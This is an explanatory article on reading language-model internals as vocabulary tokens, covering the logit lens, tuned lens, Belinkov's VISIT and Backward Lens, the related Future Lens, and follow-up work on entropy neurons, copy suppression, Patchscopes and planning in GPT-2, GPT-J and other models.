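# Reading language model internals as words: Yonatan Belinkov's VISIT and Backward Lens, and the related Future Lens

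## Reading hidden states as words, and who made the three tools

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and nearly everything it computes to do so is a list of numbers. Between May 2023 and February 2024, three papers presented tools for translating such lists into words from the model's own vocabulary. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) drew a single GPT-2 prediction as a graph with words labeling its nodes. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) decoded one internal vector into several of the words the model would produce next. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) applied the translation to training, to the corrections a model's weights receive when it learns a new answer.

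Yonatan Belinkov wrote VISIT with Shahar Katz and supervised Katz's master's thesis on the same work. He wrote Backward Lens with Katz, Mor Geva and Lior Wolf. Koyena Pal, Jiuding Sun, Andrew Yuan, Byron Wallace and David Bau wrote Future Lens, which was published at CoNLL, a conference on natural language learning. Belinkov is not an author of that paper, but he and Bau worked together on ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts in a model's weights, and on a study of how far simple linear maps can extract facts from hidden states. Future Lens cites all three works and VISIT.

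Belinkov is an associate professor of computer science at the Technion in Israel, where he works on how language models arrive at their answers and how to control them (Technion, *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, 2026). He was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Kempner Institute for the 2025–26 academic year (Lang, *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, 2025).

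### From a prompt to a prediction

All three tools are for reading the internals of a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. CounterFact, the dataset of factual statements that Katz and Belinkov took their test prompts from, contains items such as the prompt "The capital of Norway is" with the correct answer "Oslo". We can use this prompt to follow a transformer's computation.

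The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers alter the vectors one after another. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer.

Each layer computes an update for the vector at every position and adds it to what is already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After ten layers, it contains the token's original embedding plus everything those layers added, and the next layer takes it as input.

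A layer makes its additions through two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For every position, it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the hidden state with three learned matrices. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, turns the results into attention scores that add up to one, and sums the values weighted by those scores. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each on its own slice of the vectors. At the last position of the Norway prompt, one head could give most of its weight to the token "Norway" and move information about the country to that position. A fourth matrix, W_O, combines the heads' results into a full-length vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

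The other part, the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It has two matrices with a nonlinear function f between them:

MLP(x) = f(x · FF1) · FF2

Both matrices consist of thousands of vectors, called neurons, each as long as a hidden state. Each matrix usually has about four times as many neurons as a hidden state has entries. The better the input x matches a neuron in FF1, the larger the resulting number. The function f turns these numbers into coefficients for the neurons in FF2, and the MLP layer adds the weighted sum of the FF2 neurons to the residual stream. So if a neuron in FF1 matches well when the text is about capitals, the corresponding neuron in FF2 can add a vector that favours the names of cities.

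GPT-2 also applies a layer norm before each part and again after the last layer. A layer norm shifts and rescales a vector's entries to a standard average and spread, then adjusts each entry with learned weights.

The last step is to turn the final hidden state into text. The decoding matrix D, which many papers call the unembedding matrix, holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final hidden state by D to get a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In GPT-2, the decoding matrix is the embedding matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the same 1,600 numbers represent "Oslo" as input and as output.

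### The logit lens

Normally this last step happens once, at the top of the stack. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist tried it on the layers in between. The post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), treats the embedding matrix as a dictionary that one can consult at any point of the computation, and gives the procedure the name logit lens. Katz and Belinkov write it as

LL(x) = softmax(ln_f(x) · D)

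where x is any vector as long as a hidden state and ln_f is the model's final layer norm. Nothing in the formula needs training, since both ln_f and D come with the model.

Consider a toy example with two-number vectors and no layer norm. The vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors Paris (1, 0), London (0, 1) and "the" (−1, 0), and some layer holds the hidden state (2, 1). Multiplying the hidden state by each token's vector, entry by entry, and adding the products gives Paris a score of 2, London 1 and "the" −2. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, 10.24, gives the lens's output for this hidden state, which is roughly 72% Paris, 27% London and 1% "the".

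On GPT-2 the readings made sense surprisingly often. In *interpreting GPT* the earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, the next ones give words of the right part of speech or register, and the later ones give the final prediction, often well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" and only in later layers "oregressive", the correct ending. Some readings from the middle layers are better than the model's output. After "model with 175", where the text continues with "billion", the lens gives "million", which is the right kind of word, but the model finally predicts a comma.

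Nothing in the transformer's design guarantees that this will work. One could build a model that makes the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotates all its vectors at the start of each layer, and the dictionary would then be useless everywhere except at the top. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. The first is that each layer only adds to a shared stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. The second is that training usually penalises the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. For example, one change of size 2 adds a penalty of 4, while two changes of size 1 add a total penalty of 2.

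Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, express the same point as an equation in which the final hidden state equals the hidden state at a given layer plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens sets that sum to zero, so it shows what the model would output if every remaining layer added nothing.

The post's author calls the method a lens because it extracts some of the information in the hidden states and presumably misses the rest. One of the post's examples supports this. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the readings only in the last few layers. In an addendum, the author looked at the first "plasma" and tracked the token's rank among all 50,257 tokens, instead of looking only at the top token. By this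 measure the word stayed well preserved through the layers, although the top token alone would have suggested that it had vanished.

### Where it breaks down, and the trained repair

All this assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced a corrected version called the Jacobian lens, attributes the unreadable results in early layers to that assumption. In the toy case, if an early layer stores the same content with the two axes swapped, as (1, 2), the lens gives London about 71% and Paris 26%. The reading is wrong even though the content is intact, and nothing in the output indicates the error.

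Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model, which were all released later. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and the OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

They also found that, averaged over a large body of text, the lens systematically gives some tokens more probability, and others less, than the model's final output does. The gap was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. With a bias of that size, part of the change from one layer's reading to the next is predictable before the model processes any prompt, so it would be a mistake to treat the sequence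 of readings as a record of the model revising its prediction in response to the prompt.

The logit lens seems to work unusually well on GPT-2. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a test from 2026, the plain logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Katz and Belinkov ran VISIT's measurements on GPT-2 medium, so their readings are probably more trustworthy than they would be on BLOOM. For the same reason, their results may not hold for other models.

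The repair that Belrose and colleagues proposed, the tuned lens, inserts a trained translation step for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the toy case it would swap the two axes back. The vector b approximates what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens assumes is zero. The researchers froze the model and adjusted only A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. The resulting lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the model families they tried, with models of up to 20 billion parameters, and had much less bias. When they removed the hidden-state directions that most affected the tuned lens, they found that these also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

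Belinkov and his co-authors knew of this work but chose the older method for both papers. In VISIT, Katz and Belinkov say they wanted to see the model's interim hypotheses, which a lens trained to agree with the final output might obscure. They add that the translators apply only to hidden states between layers, whereas VISIT reads smaller parts, such as single heads and neurons. In Backward Lens, Katz and colleagues say that learned transformations mainly serve to shortcut a model's computation and need their own training, and that they omitted these transformations to keep the focus on the main findings.

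The argument about interim hypotheses is fair, since a decoder that has learned to produce the final answer is poorly suited to finding out what came before it. But when a projection from the plain logit lens looks like nonsense, we can't tell whether the vector has no wordlike content or has content in other coordinates. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adds that the shared-coordinates assumption may hold less well for components inside the attention and MLP parts than for the residual stream. VISIT is mostly used to read those components, and the tuned lens doesn't help with them.

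### Observation, transplant, and proof with editing

Even a clear reading shows only which tokens a vector favours, not whether any later layer uses them. Zhang and colleagues therefore class vocabulary projection, their general term for multiplying internal vectors by the decoding matrix, as correlational, and recommend lightweight methods of this kind for generating hypotheses and for screening. VISIT is entirely observational. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that they used no causal techniques and leave it to later work to check their findings by intervention.

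Pal and colleagues do intervene, by transplanting a hidden state. They copy it from one run of the model into another run on an unrelated prompt and check whether the second run then produces the same words as the first. If a state from "Madison Square Garden is located in" makes the generic prompt "Tell me something about" continue with "New York City", that one vector must have carried the information.

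In Backward Lens, Katz and colleagues first prove what form a gradient must take for a prompt of a given length. A gradient is the matrix that shows how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. From this proof they derive an account of how an MLP layer stores a new fact. They test the account by changing the weights directly, without computing a gradient, and checking whether the model gives the new answer.

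## What VISIT observed in GPT-2's forward pass

Katz and Belinkov wanted to know which vectors inside the attention part of a layer already carry the words that come out of it. For that they needed a number for how similar two vocabulary projections are, and they took one from earlier work by Guy Dar and colleagues. The score I_k is the share of the top k projected tokens that two vectors have in common:

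I_k(x₁, x₂) = (number of tokens in the top k of both x₁ and x₂) / k

With k = 50, two lists that share 20 tokens score 0.4. Two random lists of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 share about 0.05 tokens on average, which gives a score of 0.001. Two random vectors score slightly higher, 0.002, because the decoding step tends to rank some tokens higher whatever the vector.

VISIT studied GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on 100 CounterFact prompts that the model answers correctly. These prompts are not typical, since the model gets only about 8% of CounterFact right and often answers with a function word such as "the". Katz and Belinkov therefore repeated the attention measurements on unfiltered prompts and got almost the same results. They also reran some of the measurements on the larger GPT-2 XL and saw the same patterns.

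### From stored values to the attention output

When the researchers projected the attention heads' outputs directly into words, these did not overlap with the words from the output of the attention part, the output of the layer or the model's final output. Overlap appeared once they multiplied each head's output by its share of the matrix W_O. It grew with depth and fell somewhat in the last layers. They concluded that the numbers in a head's output are coefficients that set how much of each neuron in W_O the model adds, so the output can be read as words only after this multiplication.

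VISIT then ranked the heads in each layer by norm, the length of the vector each head contributes. Only the few heads with the largest norm shared many top tokens with the attention output. Similarly, among the values that a head collects from earlier tokens, those with the highest attention scores matched the head's projection best, and from the fourth layer on, only the top one to three had any real overlap with it.

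This is partly arithmetic, since the largest term in any sum of vectors tends to share its top tokens with the total, whatever the vectors mean. It is more informative that so few terms dominate each sum.

Queries and keys were unreadable. They had almost no tokens in common with each other or with the values, even after the researchers combined the query and key matrices. Katz and Belinkov suggest that a head might link unrelated ideas, so that a key about sports leads to a value about the weather. Alternatively, queries and keys might use different coordinates from the rest of the model, since they never enter the residual stream.

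The prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" shows how the parts that can be read as words combine in one attention block. At the block's input, the lens gives "Tokyo" a probability below 1%. After the layer norm, the top token is "London", which is a capital but not Japan's. One of the stored values comes from the token "Japan", and its projection is close to the model's answer. Of the two largest heads, one projects to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other to "cities". After the model adds the attention output to the residual stream, the probability of "Tokyo" is 25%.

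### How the graph is built

VISIT draws this kind of trace for any prompt. It runs the model once, records the input and output of every matrix multiplication at the last token, and lays them out from left to right as a graph. Each node is a vector, such as a hidden state, a value, a head's output or a single neuron, and its label is the top token in its projection. The user picks a target token, normally the model's answer, and each node's colour shows how high that token ranks in its projection. Edges represent multiplications and additions. An edge is wider when the attention score or activation is larger or, for an addition, when the added vector has a larger norm.

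The complete graph has many thousands of nodes even for GPT-2 small, so VISIT prunes it. It keeps every head but shows only the keys and values with the highest attention scores. It also shows only the W_O and MLP neurons with the largest positive or negative coefficients.

A user can then trace a result backwards. For the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of", the probability of "Argentina" rises from under 1% to about 63% in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The widest edge leads back to head 11, whose top token is "Argentina", and from there to a value that came from the token "Aires".

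### A head that pushes against the answer

Katz and Belinkov's first case study used a well-understood prompt about a shopping trip by Mary and John. The prompt breaks off just before the name of the person John hands a drink to, and GPT-2 small fills in "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found which heads matter for this prompt by changing parts of the model. Some heads copy "Mary" to the output, and a few "negative" heads lower its score. The same heads stood out in VISIT's graph of a single run. "Mary" ranks at the very bottom of the layer 10 negative head's projection. The head gets this content from the value stored for the token "Mary".

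In the same graph, the output of layer 10's attention part seems to contradict the result of adding it to the residual stream. The output's top word is "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%, but after the addition "Mary" is at almost 93%.

Suppose, leaving layer norm aside, that the residual stream gives "Mary" a score of 5 and "John" 2, and the attention part adds 0.2 and 1. Decoded on its own, the addition gives "John" 69% and "Mary" 31%. But the total scores are 5.2 for "Mary" and 3 for "John", so "Mary" only drops from 95% to 90%. The label "John" correctly shows the direction of the change, but not its size or what was already in the stream, so it doesn't measure the component's effect on the prediction. The lens also rescales every vector to a standard spread before decoding, so a short vector can produce as confident a reading as a long one.

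Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this problem in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they subtracted its output from the final hidden state and recorded how the score of the correct token changed. They compared this change with the head's projection, using the scale that the final layer norm had applied to the full hidden state. This method is more careful than the plain lens, but the two values still differed by 49% of the average effect. The comparison covers only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

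From the graph, Katz and Belinkov guessed that the layer 10 head works like an if statement, weakening the prediction "Mary" when the input already points strongly to it, perhaps to avoid a heavy penalty for a confident mistake. Later in 2023, *Copy Suppression*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, established a very similar mechanism by experiment. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

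### Layer norm as a filter

Layer norm is in the model for numerical stability, but Katz and Belinkov found that it also changes which words the lens reads from a hidden state. They applied the lens to hidden states before and after the first layer norm in a layer. In layer 15, the top ten tokens of the average hidden state included "the", "not" and "a" before the norm. After the norm, "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond" were in the top ten and those three were not. Random vectors did not show this pattern. They concluded that layer norm acts as a filter that ranks function words lower and lets content words into the computation that follows.

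The pattern is less clean in other layers. In layer 13, "the" and "not" stay in the top ten after the norm. In the last layer, the tokens that lose most include "English", "Russian" and "German".

Work by Baroni and colleagues seems at first to contradict the idea that layer norm acts as a filter. They replaced the division by each vector's own spread with division by a fixed number, one layer norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. All four sizes of GPT-2 kept working, and their prediction error rose by only 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered test set. Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer norm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling.

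But the two results are about different parts of the operation. The lens ends with its own layer norm, which would cancel out a change that only rescaled the vector, so what Katz and Belinkov saw must come mainly from the learned weights and offsets. Baroni and colleagues kept those, so the filter could be real. Neither team tested whether the next part of the layer would compute anything different if the function words stayed in.

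### Neurons that are always active

While browsing the graphs, Katz and Belinkov noticed that some neurons in the second MLP matrix appeared for every prompt. They checked this on their 100 prompts. In each of layers 18 to 23, at least one neuron is among the 100 most active of 4,096 more than 85% of the time, compared with about 2% if activity were random. In each of these layers, at least one such neuron projects to function words, which are wrong answers to all the prompts.

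These neurons have exceptionally large norms, but their projections are unusually close to uniform, so they favour no token strongly. They also have a few extremely large entries, which contribute to what other researchers call rogue dimensions (positions in a hidden state with much larger values than the rest). Katz and Belinkov named them regularization neurons and suggested that they add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream.

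*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) independently described the same class of neurons, calling them entropy neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, including Belinkov, then worked out what these neurons do. A small set of directions in the hidden state, about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 small, has almost no effect on the decoding matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This barely changes any token's score directly, but it increases the hidden state's norm, so the final layer norm shrinks the state's other components.

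For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax gives them 73% and 27%. If the layer norm halves both scores, the result is 62% and 38%. The tokens keep the same order, but the model is less confident.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity and measured the change in prediction error, first normally and then with the scale of the final layer norm held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 medium, the model in which Katz and Belinkov first saw such neurons. Fixing the three strongest entropy neurons in the last layer increased the error of the original model but had no effect in the version without layer norm's variable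 scaling.

The original guess was partly right, since these neurons do regulate the output and rarely change which token comes first. But their effect varies, and the lens cannot show the effect, which works through directions that the decoding matrix ignores. In GPT-2 small, for instance, one of these neurons becomes more active when a text repeats itself and lowers the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues tested only the last layer, so the role of the neurons in layers 18 to 22 is less certain.

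Two papers from 2025 extend the finding. *Context Copying Modulation* found that switching off entropy neurons was more likely than switching off random neurons to change whether a model relied on the prompt or on its stored knowledge. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break hidden states into simpler components. Some of the most frequently active components lay in the same ignored directions and were hard to interpret from the tokens that activated them.

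The function words have a separate explanation. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied rogue, or outlier, dimensions in the last layer of eight newer models. In Pythia-12B, 36 of 5,120 dimensions were outliers. When they set those 36 to zero, the model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and it predicted a wider range of tokens. When they kept only those 36, it predicted just 195 different tokens over 50,000 texts, most often "the". Five of the eight models behaved this way, while the other three differed in various respects. In most of these models, then, the outliers support a useful default of guessing common words. Macocco and colleagues also found signs that the second matrix of the last MLP layer helps produce the outliers, which fits the link Katz and Belinkov drew.

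### What the labels and the pruning leave out

Besides the lack of interventions, the main limits Katz and Belinkov name are that they pruned by activation size and used word overlap as a proxy for meaning. Later researchers intervened on the layer 10 head and on entropy neurons, and both times the interventions revealed something essential that the projection could not show.

The pruning assumes that the most active neurons determine the prediction. The researchers say they cannot rule out that less active neurons matter, and that the graph might therefore mislead. Regularization neurons pass the activation threshold on almost every prompt, so they take up space in the graph without revealing anything about the particular prompt. A neuron's contribution also depends on its norm, so a moderately active neuron with a long vector can add more than a very active one with a short vector.

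I_k can miss a shared meaning because it counts "Argentina" and "Argentine" as different tokens, whereas a generous human reader may see a shared meaning that isn't there. I_k also ignores the order of the tokens within the top 50.

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), a later tool, combines a heatmap of decoded hidden states at every layer and token position with a flow diagram that traces contributions back from the output. For models whose input and output matrices differ, it blends the two, giving the input matrix more weight in early layers. Like VISIT, it estimates contributions from vector size by default and can hide the weaker attention links. But users can also replace part of a hidden state with the vector of a chosen token and rerun the model.

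In an example from Brunello and colleagues, Mistral 7B has to reverse the number 13843234 and answers 43234381, swapping the 8 and the 3 near the end. The heatmap shows an "8" in the MLP output of a late layer, at the position where the model should have written it. When the researchers inserted an "8" at that point, the two digits came out in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end. This confirms that the inserted vector affects the answer, but it doesn't show that a missing "8" was the whole cause of the error.

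VISIT's labels are also a difficulty, because it names each node after one token and many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a neuron's vector into parts that each have a clear meaning. The method searches close to the neuron's vector for a direction along which a few tokens score far from all the others. It records that direction, masks its main tokens, and searches again.

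They tested the parts on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by having the model describe a neuron's vector in words. Removing one part made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the descriptions, while removing a different part of the same neuron made those tokens somewhat more frequent. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly took the top tokens from the ordinary projection and masked them, did no better than chance on Gemma. So a reader of a VISIT graph can't recover a neuron's several meanings just by looking further down its list of tokens.

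Some vectors control what a model does even though they have no readable label. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, each computed as a model's average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task minus its average on prompts without them. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task with no examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, this worked although the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer of the unsteered model. For naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in only 5.6% of cases. A small neural network trained as a decoder could recover the answer in five of the ten combinations, but every decoder failed in the other five.

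Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but counted the lens as successful only if it identified the answer as the next token. The scoring does not affect his other result, which is more relevant to VISIT. Even function vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy projected to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". In a VISIT graph, a vector like this would get a meaningless label and a colour that suggests it is unrelated to the answer.

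## What trained decoders and transplants showed in Future Lens

Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". At the token "in", the model only has to produce "New". It computes "York" in a separate step after "New" is added to the text, when it can read the whole prompt again. Pal and colleagues asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York". They number tokens by their distance ahead, so N = 0 is the next token ("New"), N = 1 is "York" and N = 2 is "City".

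The logit lens is poorly suited to this question because its decoding matrix is trained to predict the next token. A hidden state could contain "York" in a form that this matrix doesn't decode. Pal and colleagues therefore compared four other ways of extracting the later tokens.

### Two linear maps and two transplants

The most direct method is a linear map from one hidden state to a score for each of GPT-J's 50,400 vocabulary entries. The researchers trained a separate map for each layer and distance N. Given the state at "in", the map for N = 1 should score "York" highest.

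The next method also uses a linear map, but its output is another hidden state:

f(state at "in", layer l) ≈ state at "New", last layer

GPT-J predicts "York" from the state on the right, so GPT-J's decoding matrix can turn the map's output into words. The method is the same as the tuned lens, but applied one token further ahead.

The other two methods use GPT-J itself as the decoder. One transplants the state from "in" into a fixed, generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The copied state replaces the state of the prompt's last token at the layer it was copied from, and the remaining layers continue from there.

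A transplant may fail even if the information is there, because the generic prompt may not bring it out. The fourth method therefore replaces the words of the generic prompt with a soft prompt, ten trained vectors that take the place of word embeddings. Training keeps GPT-J's weights frozen and adjusts only these vectors, so that after the transplant the model's probabilities for the N = 1 token are as close as possible to those in the original run. Each layer has its own soft prompt.

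### Results on GPT-J

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 entries. The researchers sampled text from the Pile, the dataset GPT-J was trained on. They used 100,000 token positions to train the linear maps, 10,000 of these to train the soft prompts, and another 1,000 for testing. They kept only positions where GPT-J predicts the next token correctly. A decoder's accuracy is how often its top token matches GPT-J's top token the same number of tokens ahead.

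The soft prompts did best, with an accuracy of more than 48% at N = 1. A bigram model, which predicts from how often one token follows another, reached 20.1%. Future Lens also reports layer 14 accuracy separately for short and long tokens. Weighting those figures by how common each kind is gives about 49% for the soft prompt, 25% for each of the linear maps and 20% for the fixed prompts.

The soft prompt outperforms the linear map with far fewer trained parameters. Its ten vectors of 4,096 entries are about 41,000 numbers, while a linear map between two hidden states has almost 17 million. Unlike the linear map, the soft prompt has access to GPT-J's remaining layers, which can process the state further before anything is decoded.

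Accuracy at N = 1 rose steeply with the model's confidence in its next-token prediction, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. So a reading is fairly trustworthy only when the model's confidence is high.

On names of several tokens, such as "New York City", the soft prompt reached 44%, 42% and 37% for N = 1, 2 and 3. Pal and colleagues describe these figures as similar to or slightly below its overall results, which suggests that the overall results don't come mostly from fixed names whose first token nearly determines the rest.

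Future Lens also states that the soft prompt beats the linear maps for every type of token, but its figures contain one exception. When the last token of the prompt is in capitals without a space before it, the soft prompt scores 23.3% and the map to the vocabulary scores 29.2%. Only about 24 test tokens are of this type, so the difference amounts to one or two tokens and probably means nothing.

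The Future Lens tool uses the soft prompts to build a grid showing, for every layer and token position, the four tokens that the model produces after the transplant. With the prompt "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" give places such as Australia. Later layers give "movie" followed by "Back to the", and layer 25 gives "Back to the Future". In those intermediate layers, the film's title is already present even though the predicted next word is wrong. A lens limited to the next token would not show this.

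### How much of the answer was in the hidden state

The paper's abstract attributes the 48% to "a single hidden state", but the model also receives true tokens during the transplant tests. At N = 1, the researchers add the true next token to the second run, so the model receives both the state from "in" and the word "New" before it has to produce "York". At N = 3, it receives three true tokens. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, so the comparison between the two kinds of method is uneven.

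The bigram baseline, which uses only the preceding token and how often pairs occur, reaches 20.1%, a rough estimate of how much this help adds. The soft prompt scores far higher, so the transplanted state probably contributes a lot. The fixed prompts in layer 14 do not beat the baseline. A closer control would run the same soft prompt with the true token and a hidden state from unrelated text. Any remaining accuracy would come from the soft prompt and the extra token.

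It is also unclear whether the state contains "York" or only information from which GPT-J can compute it. After a transplant in layer 14, another 14 layers process the vector. The state might represent that the arena is in New York City, and the later layers could combine this with the word "New" to produce "York". The linear maps can do much less computation, so their 25% is a more cautious estimate of what can be read directly from the state.

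For N = 0, accuracy is highest in the last layer. Pal and colleagues take the middle-layer peak for later tokens as a sign that information about those tokens is located there. But part of the decline after that peak follows from the method. The model produces "York" at the position of "New", and information from the transplanted vector can reach that position only through attention in the layers above the transplant. One such layer remains after a transplant in layer 27, and none remains after a transplant in layer 28. The soft prompt's accuracy at N = 1 would therefore fall towards the end even if the last layers contained "York" in full.

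A successful transplant shows that the state is enough to produce the later token under these conditions. But in the original run, GPT-J can attend to "Madison Square Garden" when it reaches "York", so it may not use the state at "in" to produce the later token. All the experiments used one model. They also used only positions where it had already predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy on unselected text would probably be lower.

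### Patchscopes

Future Lens always moves a hidden state to the last token of the new prompt and keeps it in the same layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, who cite Future Lens among earlier inspection methods, developed a more general framework called Patchscopes. It takes a hidden state from any layer and position, transforms it if necessary, and inserts it at any layer and position of a second prompt, which can even run on a different model. The researcher writes the second prompt to suit the question, for example so that the model describes the entity the state represents. The soft-prompt transplant is a Patchscope that uses a trained prompt instead of a written one.

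Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which studies when a model settles on its answer during a written chain of reasoning. At each step, they projected the hidden states with the logit lens and looked at the probability of the correct answer, then checked the results with Patchscopes. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps in the middle of the network and 74.7% in the final layer. The logit lens alone found the answer in 0% of steps in the middle and 1.5% in the final layer. In almost all the remaining steps, about a quarter of the total, only Patchscopes found it.

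Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure that seldom shows an answer too early. That seems right if Patchscopes is the better guide to what the state contains. However, the model that decodes a transplanted state can also do some of the reasoning, so Patchscopes may produce an answer when the state contains only the information needed to work it out. We can't tell from the agreement rates alone how many of the extra detections arise this way.

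### Planning, or features that stay useful

If the state at "in" does contain "York", the model may be preparing for later tokens, or the information it needs to predict "New" may also be useful one step later. In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine called these two explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. To separate them, they trained models so that errors on later tokens could not influence the computation at earlier positions. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task built to require it. On ordinary text, their results mostly favoured breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

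Future Lens is compatible with both explanations. To produce "New", GPT-J has to identify the arena's location as New York City, and "York" follows from the same fact. Evidence for planning would have to show that a later token affects the words before it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this requirement into a test. They used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activations into components. A component counts as a plan for a later token if it meets two conditions:

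- The later token is among the top tokens when the decoding matrix projects the component into the vocabulary.
- Subtracting the component at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

Nainani and colleagues tried it on the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "rabbit" and "habit" active before it begins the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" makes the line end in "habit". Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no component met both conditions. The components that favour "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word, which they call improvisation.

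On 60 short programming tasks that the model solves correctly, they found both planning and improvisation, sometimes at successive tokens of the same program. One task is to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model writes the comma after the list's name, a component already favours the token "1". Subtracting this component makes the model close the bracket instead, and the "1" never appears.

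Another of their examples is less convincing. The model writes a formula for the tetrahedral numbers that contains the factor (n + 2), and the researchers trace the plan for this "2" to the first layers at the word "find" in the task description. In such tasks, "find" usually comes before "tetrahedral number", and a transformer's computation at one word can't use later words. If that is the order here, the component at "find" can hardly be a plan for this formula, even though removing it disrupts the program.

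The first condition also relies on vocabulary projection. A plan would fail this condition if it were stored in a direction that projects to meaningless fragments, as many of the function vectors in Nadaf's study do. The test therefore gives better evidence that a plan is present than that one is absent, and the couplet result is weaker evidence than the sorting result.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

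In English, choosing between "a" and "an" requires information about the first sound of the next word, which the model has not written yet. The correct token at N = 0 therefore depends on the token at N = 1.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, used Future Lens to study this choice in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used the linear map between hidden states, which is not given the true token and has no further layers to compute with. The map takes the state from which the model predicts the article and estimates the final state one position later, from which the model predicts the following word. In late layers, the word that followed was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, a much higher rate than at randomly chosen positions.

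This is stronger evidence for information about later tokens than the 25% in GPT-J, though the figures aren't directly comparable because Kim and Lee counted the top five tokens and kept only cases in which the model's top predictions were correct for both the article and the next word. The peak is in the late layers, where the soft prompt's accuracy in Future Lens declines, which is consistent with the transplant method causing part of that decline.

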